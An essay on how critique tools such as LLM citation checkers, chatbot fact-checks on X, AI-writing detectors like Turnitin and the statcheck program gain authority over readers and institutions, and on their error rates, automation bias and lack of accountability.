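# Who audits the auditors: how tools that criticise AI output gain authority, and what checks them

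## What critique tools do and when their authority is unaccountable

A critique tool is software that looks for errors or faulty reasoning in a text or decision, whether a person or an AI system produced it. Some compare claims with their sources. Others look for invented references, bad arguments, or prose that a machine probably wrote. Many now run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so one model often checks the output of another.

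Wikipedia's volunteers have built several critique tools. *AI Source Verification*, by the editor Alaexis, describes one that works inside the article page. When an editor clicks on a reference, an LLM compares the source with the claim attached to it, and the tool labels the claim "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported".

A "not supported" label does not establish that a sentence is false, though readers may naturally take it that way. Staff at Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings university classes to Wikipedia, ran into this problem when they checked articles that a detector called Pangram had flagged as AI-written. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that nearly every cited sentence in most of these articles failed verification, meaning the information was not in the cited source. Those failures did not show whether the information was true.

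An editor can treat a critique tool's label as a flag, a finding that something may be wrong, and check the sentence. If the editor deletes the sentence without checking, the same label from the same software becomes a verdict, a finding that settles the matter. Most of the worry about critique tools is that people will treat the output of a tool meant only to inform them as a decision, including when it is wrong.

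### From a text to a finding

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the standard stages of an automated checker. The checker picks out claims worth checking, matches them against claims already checked, retrieves evidence, predicts whether each claim is true, and writes a justification.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to train language models, describes a tool that checks text against evidence. Software first splits the text into sentences. An LLM then extracts "atomic" claims, which can each be checked separately. For example, "she was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims. The system finds relevant pages, splits them into chunks and keeps the five highest-ranked. A second LLM step then checks whether the evidence supports each claim.

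Mistakes can enter before that last step. Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, describes a prototype that extracts claims, scrapes the source and passes both to a small model of 770 million parameters. Extracting a claim requires deciding which words a footnote covers. In another Phabricator discussion, a volunteer reports two ways to do this, either asking an LLM or mechanically selecting the text between the footnote and the previous one, or the start of the paragraph. If the boundary is wrong, the tool tests the source against a claim that the editor never meant it to support, and the answer "not supported" is then correct for that claim but useless for checking the citation.

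The comparison usually yields a number. In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026), a verifier gives each atomic fact a probability between 0 and 1 of being supported by a given evidence document, and a final step turns these probabilities into True, False or "not enough information". Somebody has to decide how much support is enough. One prompt in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to "avoid requiring perfection" and to accept a claim as true if its key parts are well supported. It allows only the labels true and false, so the model must choose one even when the evidence leaves the claim open. The verifier in *Stick to What You Know* has a "Not known" label, and the researchers exclude those claims when they compute the share that is supported. A proposal called the Epistemic Suite goes further and halts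 the analysis where the evidence runs out. The same sentence, checked against the same evidence, can therefore be marked true, marked false or left uncounted, depending on choices that the person reading the result will probably never see.

### From flag to block

A critique tool's final output can be a flag, a score, a verdict or an automatic block. Each of these leaves less for a person to do than the one before.

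Wikipedia's editors were flagging doubtful sentences before AI tools did, using a "citation needed" tag that leaves the sentence in place. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles carried at least one such tag as of September 2025. *Peerify* (2026) describes a similar system for scientific peer review, which flags doubtful claims in a reviewer's report and attaches the relevant passages of the manuscript so that the person overseeing the reviews can check the claims. CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for facts that contradict each other, lets editors accept or reject each finding. One editor quoted in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) liked that feature and was also impressed to see 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. It is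 unclear how many of those 126 findings an editor would open.

A score looks more exact than a flag, though it often rests on the same comparison. *CitePrism* (2026) describes a citation checker that scores each reference in a manuscript and flags some of them, using a threshold the analyst can adjust. The designers expect analysts to overrule the model where it is wrong and to document their decisions outside the tool, so someone who later sees only the tool's output may find the score without the correction. They tested the checker on a single manuscript with 104 references and state that this does not show it is ready for unsupervised use.

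Verdicts give an answer instead of a number, as the true-or-false prompt above does. At the highest level of authority, the finding triggers an action. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and then runs a "self-critique agent" over the draft. When the agent finds a sentence unsupported, its instructions are to revise the sentence, replace the citation or remove the content. Only one draft article is at stake there. The stakes are higher on social media, where, as *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* notes, companies may use AI to delete or downrank posts and to suspend the people who wrote them.

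Developers mostly describe their tools as assistants, a framing that *SoK* finds throughout the literature on automated fact-checking. Nothing suggests they are insincere, but a tool's rung depends on how it is used, whatever its developers intended. If a journal began to reject every manuscript above a certain CitePrism score, the tool would move from score to block with no change to its code.

### What the builders hope for

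The most ambitious plans would put critique tools between readers and nearly everything they read. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, published five such plans in *Design Sketches* in December 2025. Two of them are context notes for the whole web and a system that traces any claim back to its evidence. The other three come closest to criticism in the ordinary sense.

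"Rhetoric highlighting" would underline persuasive but misleading sentences as people read or write. The system would identify a text's explicit and implied claims, retrieve the relevant passages of any works the text cites, run classifiers for different kinds of rhetorical fault, estimate how serious each fault is, and choose which to show. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading (about 600 sentences, with five model calls each) would take 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cost at least a dollar at the prices of the time, perhaps far more.

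"Reliability tracking" would assess people rather than texts. It would collect a public figure's past statements, sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have an LLM score whether the facts matched primary sources, the predictions came true and the person kept the promises in good time. The system would then combine the scores into a rating for each type of statement, and unreliable figures would carry "health warnings". "Epistemic virtue evals" would assess AI systems in a similar way and rank them publicly. One test would swap the company or ideology attached to a position in an otherwise identical scenario and check whether the model's answer shifts in its maker's favour.

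Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence, because people will lie less if they know that a lie will make them look bad. That may well be right, but it works only if readers believe the ratings. The plan therefore needs the tool to have a good deal of authority.

Forethought recognises that trust is a problem. It expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings, perhaps even to build rival tools, and it calls an auditable method, and perhaps auditable individual assessments, "probably essential". It also asks how the operator can avoid lawsuits, and suggests a highly transparent method and a clear statement that the operator is only reporting what the method produced. It says that AI could also make matters "much worse", but leaves those risks for a later article. *AI tools for collective epistemics*, Forethought's short announcement of the sketches, invites readers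 to report problems that its staff may have missed.

### Authority and accountability

A source has epistemic authority when people accept its word instead of judging for themselves. A patient gives a doctor this authority, usually with good reason, by accepting a diagnosis without working through the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether software can have authority, partly because they define the word differently. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority must be in a much better position to know than the person who relies on it and must be able and prepared to help that person, who must correctly believe that this is so. Rico Hauswald's 2025 definition is looser. As Bell (2026) reports it in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, an authority is anything that gives indications of the truth strong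 enough that one should believe accordingly. Bell objects that this would make a tree an authority, because its rings reliably indicate its age. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue that AI systems cannot be experts and can hold at most a "weak" authority in certain contexts, according to a summary in *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich.

These accounts all describe when a source deserves belief, or at least when belief in it is well placed. But a critique tool can influence people without deserving belief. In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use Hauswald's idea of de facto authority to describe how AI systems shape what people believe because people treat them as trusted sources, although no institution has authorised them. Their example is education, where students ask chatbots whether they have understood a topic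 and use the answer to plan their next steps. A teacher makes the same kind of judgement but has training and certification, and a student who disagrees can go to another teacher or to the textbook. Li and colleagues find no equivalent certification, peer review or appeal for chatbots.

Such arrangements supply accountability. In 2007 the public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine or having its decision blocked or amended by the forum.

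Two features of this definition matter for critique tools. Bovens's actor is an individual or an organisation, so software cannot fill the role, and the party that owes an explanation for a bad finding is whoever built the tool or chose to act on it. And transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it. A tool may attach a fluent rationale to every flag while nobody has any duty to defend the flag. (People who audit algorithms professionally face the same question, as a field scan of their trade, titled "Who Audits the Auditors?", suggests.)

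A critique tool has unaccountable authority when three conditions all hold: its finding changes outcomes, no body can demand reasons for the finding, and no one affected can get it reversed. The demand for reasons comes from Bovens. Reversal comes from the appeal that Li and colleagues describe in schools, and it is a stricter requirement than Bovens's because a forum can punish an actor and still leave the original decision in place.

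The Wikipedia source checker does not meet the conditions for unaccountable authority. Its label changes nothing until an editor acts, and other editors can then ask her why and undo the edit. Forethought's health warnings come much closer. They are designed to change outcomes, and the sketch offers the rated person no way to correct a rating. An auditable method would let critics inspect the ratings, but nobody would have to answer the critics. The only forum the sketch mentions is a court, which it presents as a risk to avoid. The warnings are only sketched, though, and whoever builds the system could add an appeal.

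Accuracy is not part of the test, so a tool that is nearly always right can still have unaccountable authority. Some people will reply that the lack of accountability hardly matters in such a tool. The strength of that reply depends partly on what "nearly always right" means.

### How often a flag is wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe a critique tool's errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty documents that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound documents that it does not flag.

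In a hypothetical example, a critique tool checks 10,000 documents, of which 500 are faulty. It flags 80% of the faulty documents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones (a specificity of 96%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 780 | 9,220 | 10,000 |

Of the tool's 780 flags, 400 are correct, or about 51%. Someone who knows only that the tool has flagged her document should therefore think it about equally likely to be faulty or sound. The tool could still be advertised as classifying 95.2% of all documents correctly, although a program that never flagged anything would score 95%.

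The result is so poor because sound documents outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, and a small share of a large group can rival a large share of a small one. If p is the share of documents that are faulty (the base rate), the share of flags that are correct is:

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Real base rates vary a good deal. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which put the rate of quotation errors in scientific papers at 14.5%. If a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity checked such citations, about 77% of its flags would be correct. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* uses CLAIRE to estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. At exactly 3.3%, only about 41% of the same tool's flags would be correct.

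Published figures often don't allow this calculation. *SemanticCite* (2025) reports a weighted accuracy of 83.64% for its best citation checker across four classes of citation. That is a reasonable summary of overall performance, but readers can't use it to calculate the chance that a particular flag is right.

How much the 380 wrong flags matter depends on how much authority the tool has. An editor who reads all 780 flagged documents can clear the sound ones, though the work is somewhat tedious. If each flag triggers a block, 380 sound documents are blocked along with the 400 faulty ones, and the people who wrote them are the most likely to notice.

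## Why people defer to a tool's criticism

An editor with 780 flagged documents, about half of which are sound, should read each one before acting. She may well not do so, even if she isn't lazy.

### How a reader stops checking

The first reason is time. To check a citation, a reader has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the claim, while a label takes a second to read. On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and they usually get an answer within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 for *Fact-check?*. Grok named or linked a source in 30.4% of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and offered no evidence in the rest. When an answer names no source, a reader who doubts it has to find the evidence themselves.

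Accepting a flag is also safer for the person who decides, because if the flag is wrong she can blame the tool, and the harm falls mostly on whoever wrote the text. If she overrules a correct flag, she has ignored a written warning. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a 2026 review of the psychology of chatbot use that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that LLMs let people hand over responsibility for a judgement along with the work. Even the usual notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" may help them do so, because it leaves them formally responsible while they rely on the output as before.

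Fluent explanations also make criticism easier to accept. The same review describes a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has an LLM translate them into Thai, and sends the translations without being able to read them. They look so finished that checking them feels unnecessary. A critique tool's rationale can have the same effect, because an LLM can explain a mistaken flag as smoothly as a correct one.

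People who stop looking for errors probably get worse at finding them gradually, though the evidence is indirect. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations got worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that people who used generative AI for maths problems retained less knowledge, a decline that calculators and search engines had not caused. Neither finding concerns spotting faults in a text. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that losing a skill to a tool is not bad in itself, because people have always done so, and that the danger lies in delegating without any structure. That argument is fair for arithmetic, but people need the skill of finding errors to notice when a critique tool is wrong.

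Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, in which someone acts on a false alarm, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because no alarm sounded. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the 380 wrong flags can lead to errors of commission, and the 100 faulty documents the tool missed can lead to errors of omission. The errors of omission are harder to discover because nobody has a reason to open those documents.

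### Experiments with wrong advice

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while staying in charge of the reasoning.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some problems and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on others.

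People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

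In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made little difference to how often participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). The pooled results of all three experiments suggest that the limit had more effect on people who rejected a wrong answer, by making them less likely to find the right one.

The third experiment paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, more than twice the control group's 20.0%, but they still followed most of them. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

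Those participants could not easily leave a question open, though a flag should often lead a reader to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used almost always got these wrong.

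In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when AI advice was available. In another, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as flags usually do, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to advice when no money was at stake raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Small rewards and penalties made people with AI somewhat more willing to say "I don't know", but they still said it far less often than people without AI.

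### Fact-checks from an old model and a newer one

Answering a question is a different job from criticising an existing claim. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on the second job. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in December 2024, but it used fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which participants saw in March 2023.

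The researchers recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 real political headlines. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some saw a ChatGPT fact-check below every headline, some could click to reveal ChatGPT's fact-check, and some saw fact-checks written by a person. The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers as follows.

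| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not improve discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every ChatGPT fact-check than among those who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 points. The comparison somewhat favours the human fact-checks, because DeVerna and colleagues tested them a year later, and because those fact-checks stated plainly whether each headline was true, while ChatGPT gave a clear and correct answer on only 21 of the 40 headlines.

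Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT mislabelled them as false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when it said it was unsure about them. The first figure rests on four headlines and the second on two, so neither size deserves much weight. Still, the second result suggests that an honest "unsure" can do harm.

DeVerna and colleagues report two results that deference does not explain. Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false did not fall significantly. And people who chose to reveal the fact-checks were more likely to believe these headlines than people who didn't. Because people chose whether to look, the fact-checks may not have caused this difference. The researchers suspect that many of those who looked had already made up their minds, and consulted ChatGPT to confirm a belief or to see whether it was wrong.

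DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version he tested was "now outdated". *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a newer experiment, in which participants could question a live chatbot set up for fact-checking. This experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that AI fact-checks fail to improve discernment. The researchers attributed the difference to the chatbot's web search, the more recent headlines, and the live conversation, where DeVerna's participants had seen only fixed text. But they also found that wrong verdicts significantly influenced beliefs. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but there is little sign yet that readers are any better at resisting the ones that remain.

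### Grok and Perplexity on X

People already ask AI for fact-checks in large numbers outside the laboratory. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Wack and Warren cite a revised count of 1,555,275 from what appears to be a later version of the paper.

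When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, significantly less than the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Versions of Grok accessed through its API, the channel for software developers, did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below that rate. A good result for a model is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot that the public uses under the same name.

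The revised figures that Wack and Warren cite are more favourable to Grok. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and the verdicts of one version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). The 57.9% isn't an accuracy rate, because the fact-checkers disagreed too often for their verdicts to serve as an answer key.

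Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Usage also split by party, as people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Some readers therefore choose a fact-checker partly by whose side they think it is on, not just by how confident it sounds, and this is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular post.

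### The case for deference

None of this shows that deference is a mistake. According to a 2026 news report on their work, *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs*, Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system that is statistically better than its user could well give better results. Their data support this more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people working alone were right 45.8% of the time. People with the chatbot did slightly better, scoring about 51% when averaged over its right and wrong answers, but they were far too sure of themselves.

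The philosophical argument for deference comes from Joseph Raz, who developed it for law and politics in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Its directives then pre-empt those reasons, which means they replace them rather than being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this to belief. If I have good grounds to think that someone else's way of forming beliefs is more likely to reach the truth than mine, that person's belief should replace my own reasons on the matter.

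A reader might judge more claims correctly by adopting a tool's verdicts than by weighing them against her own. Suppose that the tool judges 90% of claims correctly and the reader 70%, and that their errors are independent. Over 100 claims that are either true or false, they will disagree on about 34. The tool will be right on 27 of those and the reader on 7. If she always follows the tool, she gets 90 claims right. If she sticks to her own view whenever they disagree, she gets 70, the same as without the tool. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. Overruling the tool improves on always following it only if she can pick out the 7 claims it got wrong, and unless she is good at this, she will mostly overrule it when it is right.

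Lange resists this conclusion for AI and argues that its output should count as one reason alongside the user's own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly proposes combining human and AI judgements that were made independently. In the example, Zagzebski and Lange disagree less than they seem to. If true and false claims are equally common, a reader who weighs everything properly will still side with the tool unless she is more than 90% likely to be right about that particular claim. But she has to judge that likelihood from how sure she feels, and in the experiments above, access to AI made people feel surer whether or not they were right.

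### When deference is reasonable

The arithmetic assumed that the reader knew both accuracy figures. In practice, the argument holds only if someone has measured the tool's accuracy on this kind of case, someone can still detect its errors, and the user can tell when a case is outside the tool's competence.

A single accuracy figure can badly mislead. ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines in DeVerna's experiment but confirmed only 15% of the true ones, so a reader who knew only the first number would have wrongly trusted it on true headlines. When Marcoccia's participants answered questions about films, they didn't know how accurate the advice was. They mostly took it, and would have done much better to ignore it. Researchers test fact-checking models on thousands of claims, but a user on X who asks about a particular post rarely has an accuracy figure for posts of that kind.

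Somebody also has to be able to see a tool's errors, though not necessarily the user. A patient can reasonably defer to a doctor she could never correct, because other doctors can. If every reader defers to a critique tool, nobody is left to make the independent judgements that would reveal a drop in its accuracy. Feedback helped make Shaw and Nave's participants more selective, and outside the laboratory it has to come from people who still check. There may be fewer of these people on X. The news site Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that participation in Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking scheme, declined in the three months after Grok's launch. The Wikipedia source checker's errors are easier to catch, since the source is one click away and the next editor can open it too.

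Recognising the limits of a tool's competence may be the hardest of these requirements, because the people who most need the tool usually know least about the subject. This is clearest with breaking news. Cameron Martel, a marketing researcher, told Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that language models have no existing information about events that are still unfolding, and that people seem to ask them anyway. Web search only partly solves this, since there may be little reliable reporting in the first hours. Warnings from the tool may not help either. When ChatGPT answered "unsure" about two false headlines, people became more likely to believe them.

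## How institutions turn a flag into a decision

A reader can trust a flag too much, and an institution that builds flags into its procedures can repeat that mistake thousands of times. This can happen even if nobody there trusts the tool very much. The tool's maker only supplied a number and the person who passed it on only reported it, so each can assume that somebody else makes the real decision.

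Flags can influence decisions in at least four ways. An institution may act on scores above some threshold, or someone may publish the findings. A third party may rely on the findings for its own decisions. Developers may also use a critique tool to rank or train other systems, in which case the tool affects what gets written in the first place.

### Scores that lead to accusations

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added a detector of AI-written text in 2023. Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) explains that the software splits an essay into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences, so that it can assess each sentence in context, and a model gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The instructor sees a percentage, which the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* describes as the share of the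 text that the tool rates as at least 98% likely to be AI-generated or AI-paraphrased. A busy instructor could easily misread a score of 60% as a 60% chance that the student cheated.

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose likely words. But people can write predictably too, especially in a second language. A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, summarised in Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers rewrote the non-native essays with a broader vocabulary, the false flags fell by nearly half. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's response that its own detector showed a significant gap between native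 and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its suggested minimum of 300 words.

Newer evidence shows how much depends on the choice of detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing by a native speaker. The results below are for six of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Nearly all of these manuscripts predate ChatGPT, so the researchers counted every flag as false.

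| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a manuscript and MAGE less likely, which suggests that both respond partly to style. Park and colleagues ran the detectors with their default settings and did not test Turnitin's. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Non-native speakers wrote all the manuscripts, so we can't tell from these figures whether native speakers fare better. "AI detectors are unreliable" is too crude a summary of the results, because one detector flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none.

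The leading commercial detectors seem closer to the good end of that range. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin ran its detector on 800,000 pieces of writing that predate GPT models and claimed a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it finds more than 20% AI writing. The detector makes more mistakes below 20%, and since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk instead of a number for those documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds "impressively low" false positive rates for two of Turnitin's rivals, GPTZero and Pangram, when only the label "AI" counts as a flag. If "mixed" labels and low-confidence results count too, GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold. The error rate therefore depends as much on the institution's rule as on the software, and an administrator can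 multiply false accusations just by changing which labels instructors should report.

Even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags at the scale of a university. Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's detector in autumn 2024. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the university's vice provost, estimates that a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 1,485 wrong flags. That is an upper limit at that rate, because it assumes that students wrote all the work themselves. The risk to each student also builds up. A student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrong flag if each essay carried an independent 1% risk. The risks probably aren't independent, because a student's style carries over between essays.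 In that case, fewer students would be wrongly flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times.

Turnitin meant the score to inform instructors. In its 2023 FAQ, the company says that it "does not make a determination of misconduct" and that the percentage should not be the sole basis for action. Washington State likewise bars instructors from using a detector as the only support for a case, but some did so anyway. Davis reports that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted the detector's output and no other evidence.

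In those cases the boards did what they should and decided for themselves who was guilty. But the detector's flags still determined who had to defend themselves at a hearing, which is serious for an innocent student. The figure also leaves out students who accepted a penalty before their case reached a board.

Students at Washington State had difficulty objecting because Turnitin shows its AI score to instructors but not to students. At Melbourne an instructor can share the report, but this may not help much because an AI score, unlike a plagiarism report, doesn't point to a source that both sides can check. The student has to find other evidence, such as drafts, or failing that go to court. Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that at least one American student has gone to court with some success.

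Many universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Waterloo dropped it in September 2025. Its notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), cites cost, bias and unreliability, and reports that in the university's own tests the detector more than once rated human-written text as 100% AI-generated. The University of Cape Town followed in October, citing student trust and fairness, according to the Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025). Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) set 1 January 2026 as the date for disabling it on all campuses, and Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties* reports a similar decision at the University of the Free State in South Africa.

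Melbourne has kept the detector, with safeguards. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct, and asks them to consider whether the student or the discipline tends towards formulaic prose. A reasonable argument for this approach is that instructors who lose the tool will still suspect students. Davis cites research in which even human experts, who detect AI writing better than novices do, wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software. Staff at Washington State also complained about their workload. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records that they thought it unfair for the university to buy AI products and encourage their use while offering little help to those trying to catch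 misuse.

The case for keeping the detector is weaker if it also misses most of the cheating. Mount Royal University cites a 2024 study in which Turnitin's accuracy on AI-written text was 50%, and fell to 7.9% after simple changes such as added spelling mistakes. Turnitin may have improved since then. But if a detector misses anyone who makes a few edits, the students it flags will be those who cheated without editing the text and those who didn't cheat at all.

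### Findings posted in public

The program statcheck looks much safer than an AI detector because it only does arithmetic. Psychologists report many results in a standard format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .02". Here t measures the size of an effect relative to the noise in the data, 28 reflects the sample size, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. In a standard test the first two numbers determine p, so statcheck can extract all three from a paper, recalculate p (about .036 here) and flag the mismatch. By convention a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant, so a mistake that moves p across that threshold can change a paper's conclusion.

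In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value. Retraction Watch reported in *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* that about one paper in eight had an error that affected a statistical conclusion.

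In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, then a PhD candidate at Tilburg University, used statcheck to check nearly 700,000 results in more than 50,000 psychology papers. He posted a report on each paper to PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. Statcheck's developers had said they wanted to help researchers avoid mistakes, not to shame them. But once the reports were public, an unchecked flag could damage an author's reputation.

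In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that articles had been scanned and the results published without their authors knowing or having a chance to verify the results or comment first. The society also complained that PubPeer entries were difficult to remove even after a flag turned out to be wrong. It wanted nobody to use statcheck, even in scientific articles, until the tool's false positive and false negative rates were clear.

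The society drew on the work of Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at Kaiserslautern. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he pointed out that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. A researcher who runs several tests is more likely to get a fluke result, so she may correct for this, for instance by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, the .036 in the example above becomes about .11. If she reports .11, statcheck can flag an inconsistency, although she has been more careful than a colleague who skipped the correction.

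Statcheck's developers answered in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), a letter signed by Nuijten, Hartgerink and three others. They said they had already measured the program's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its results with manual checks, and had published its shortcomings. They also defended discussing errors publicly, because in their experience writing to authors privately had not led to a single documented correction. They described the PubPeer postings as Hartgerink's independent project.

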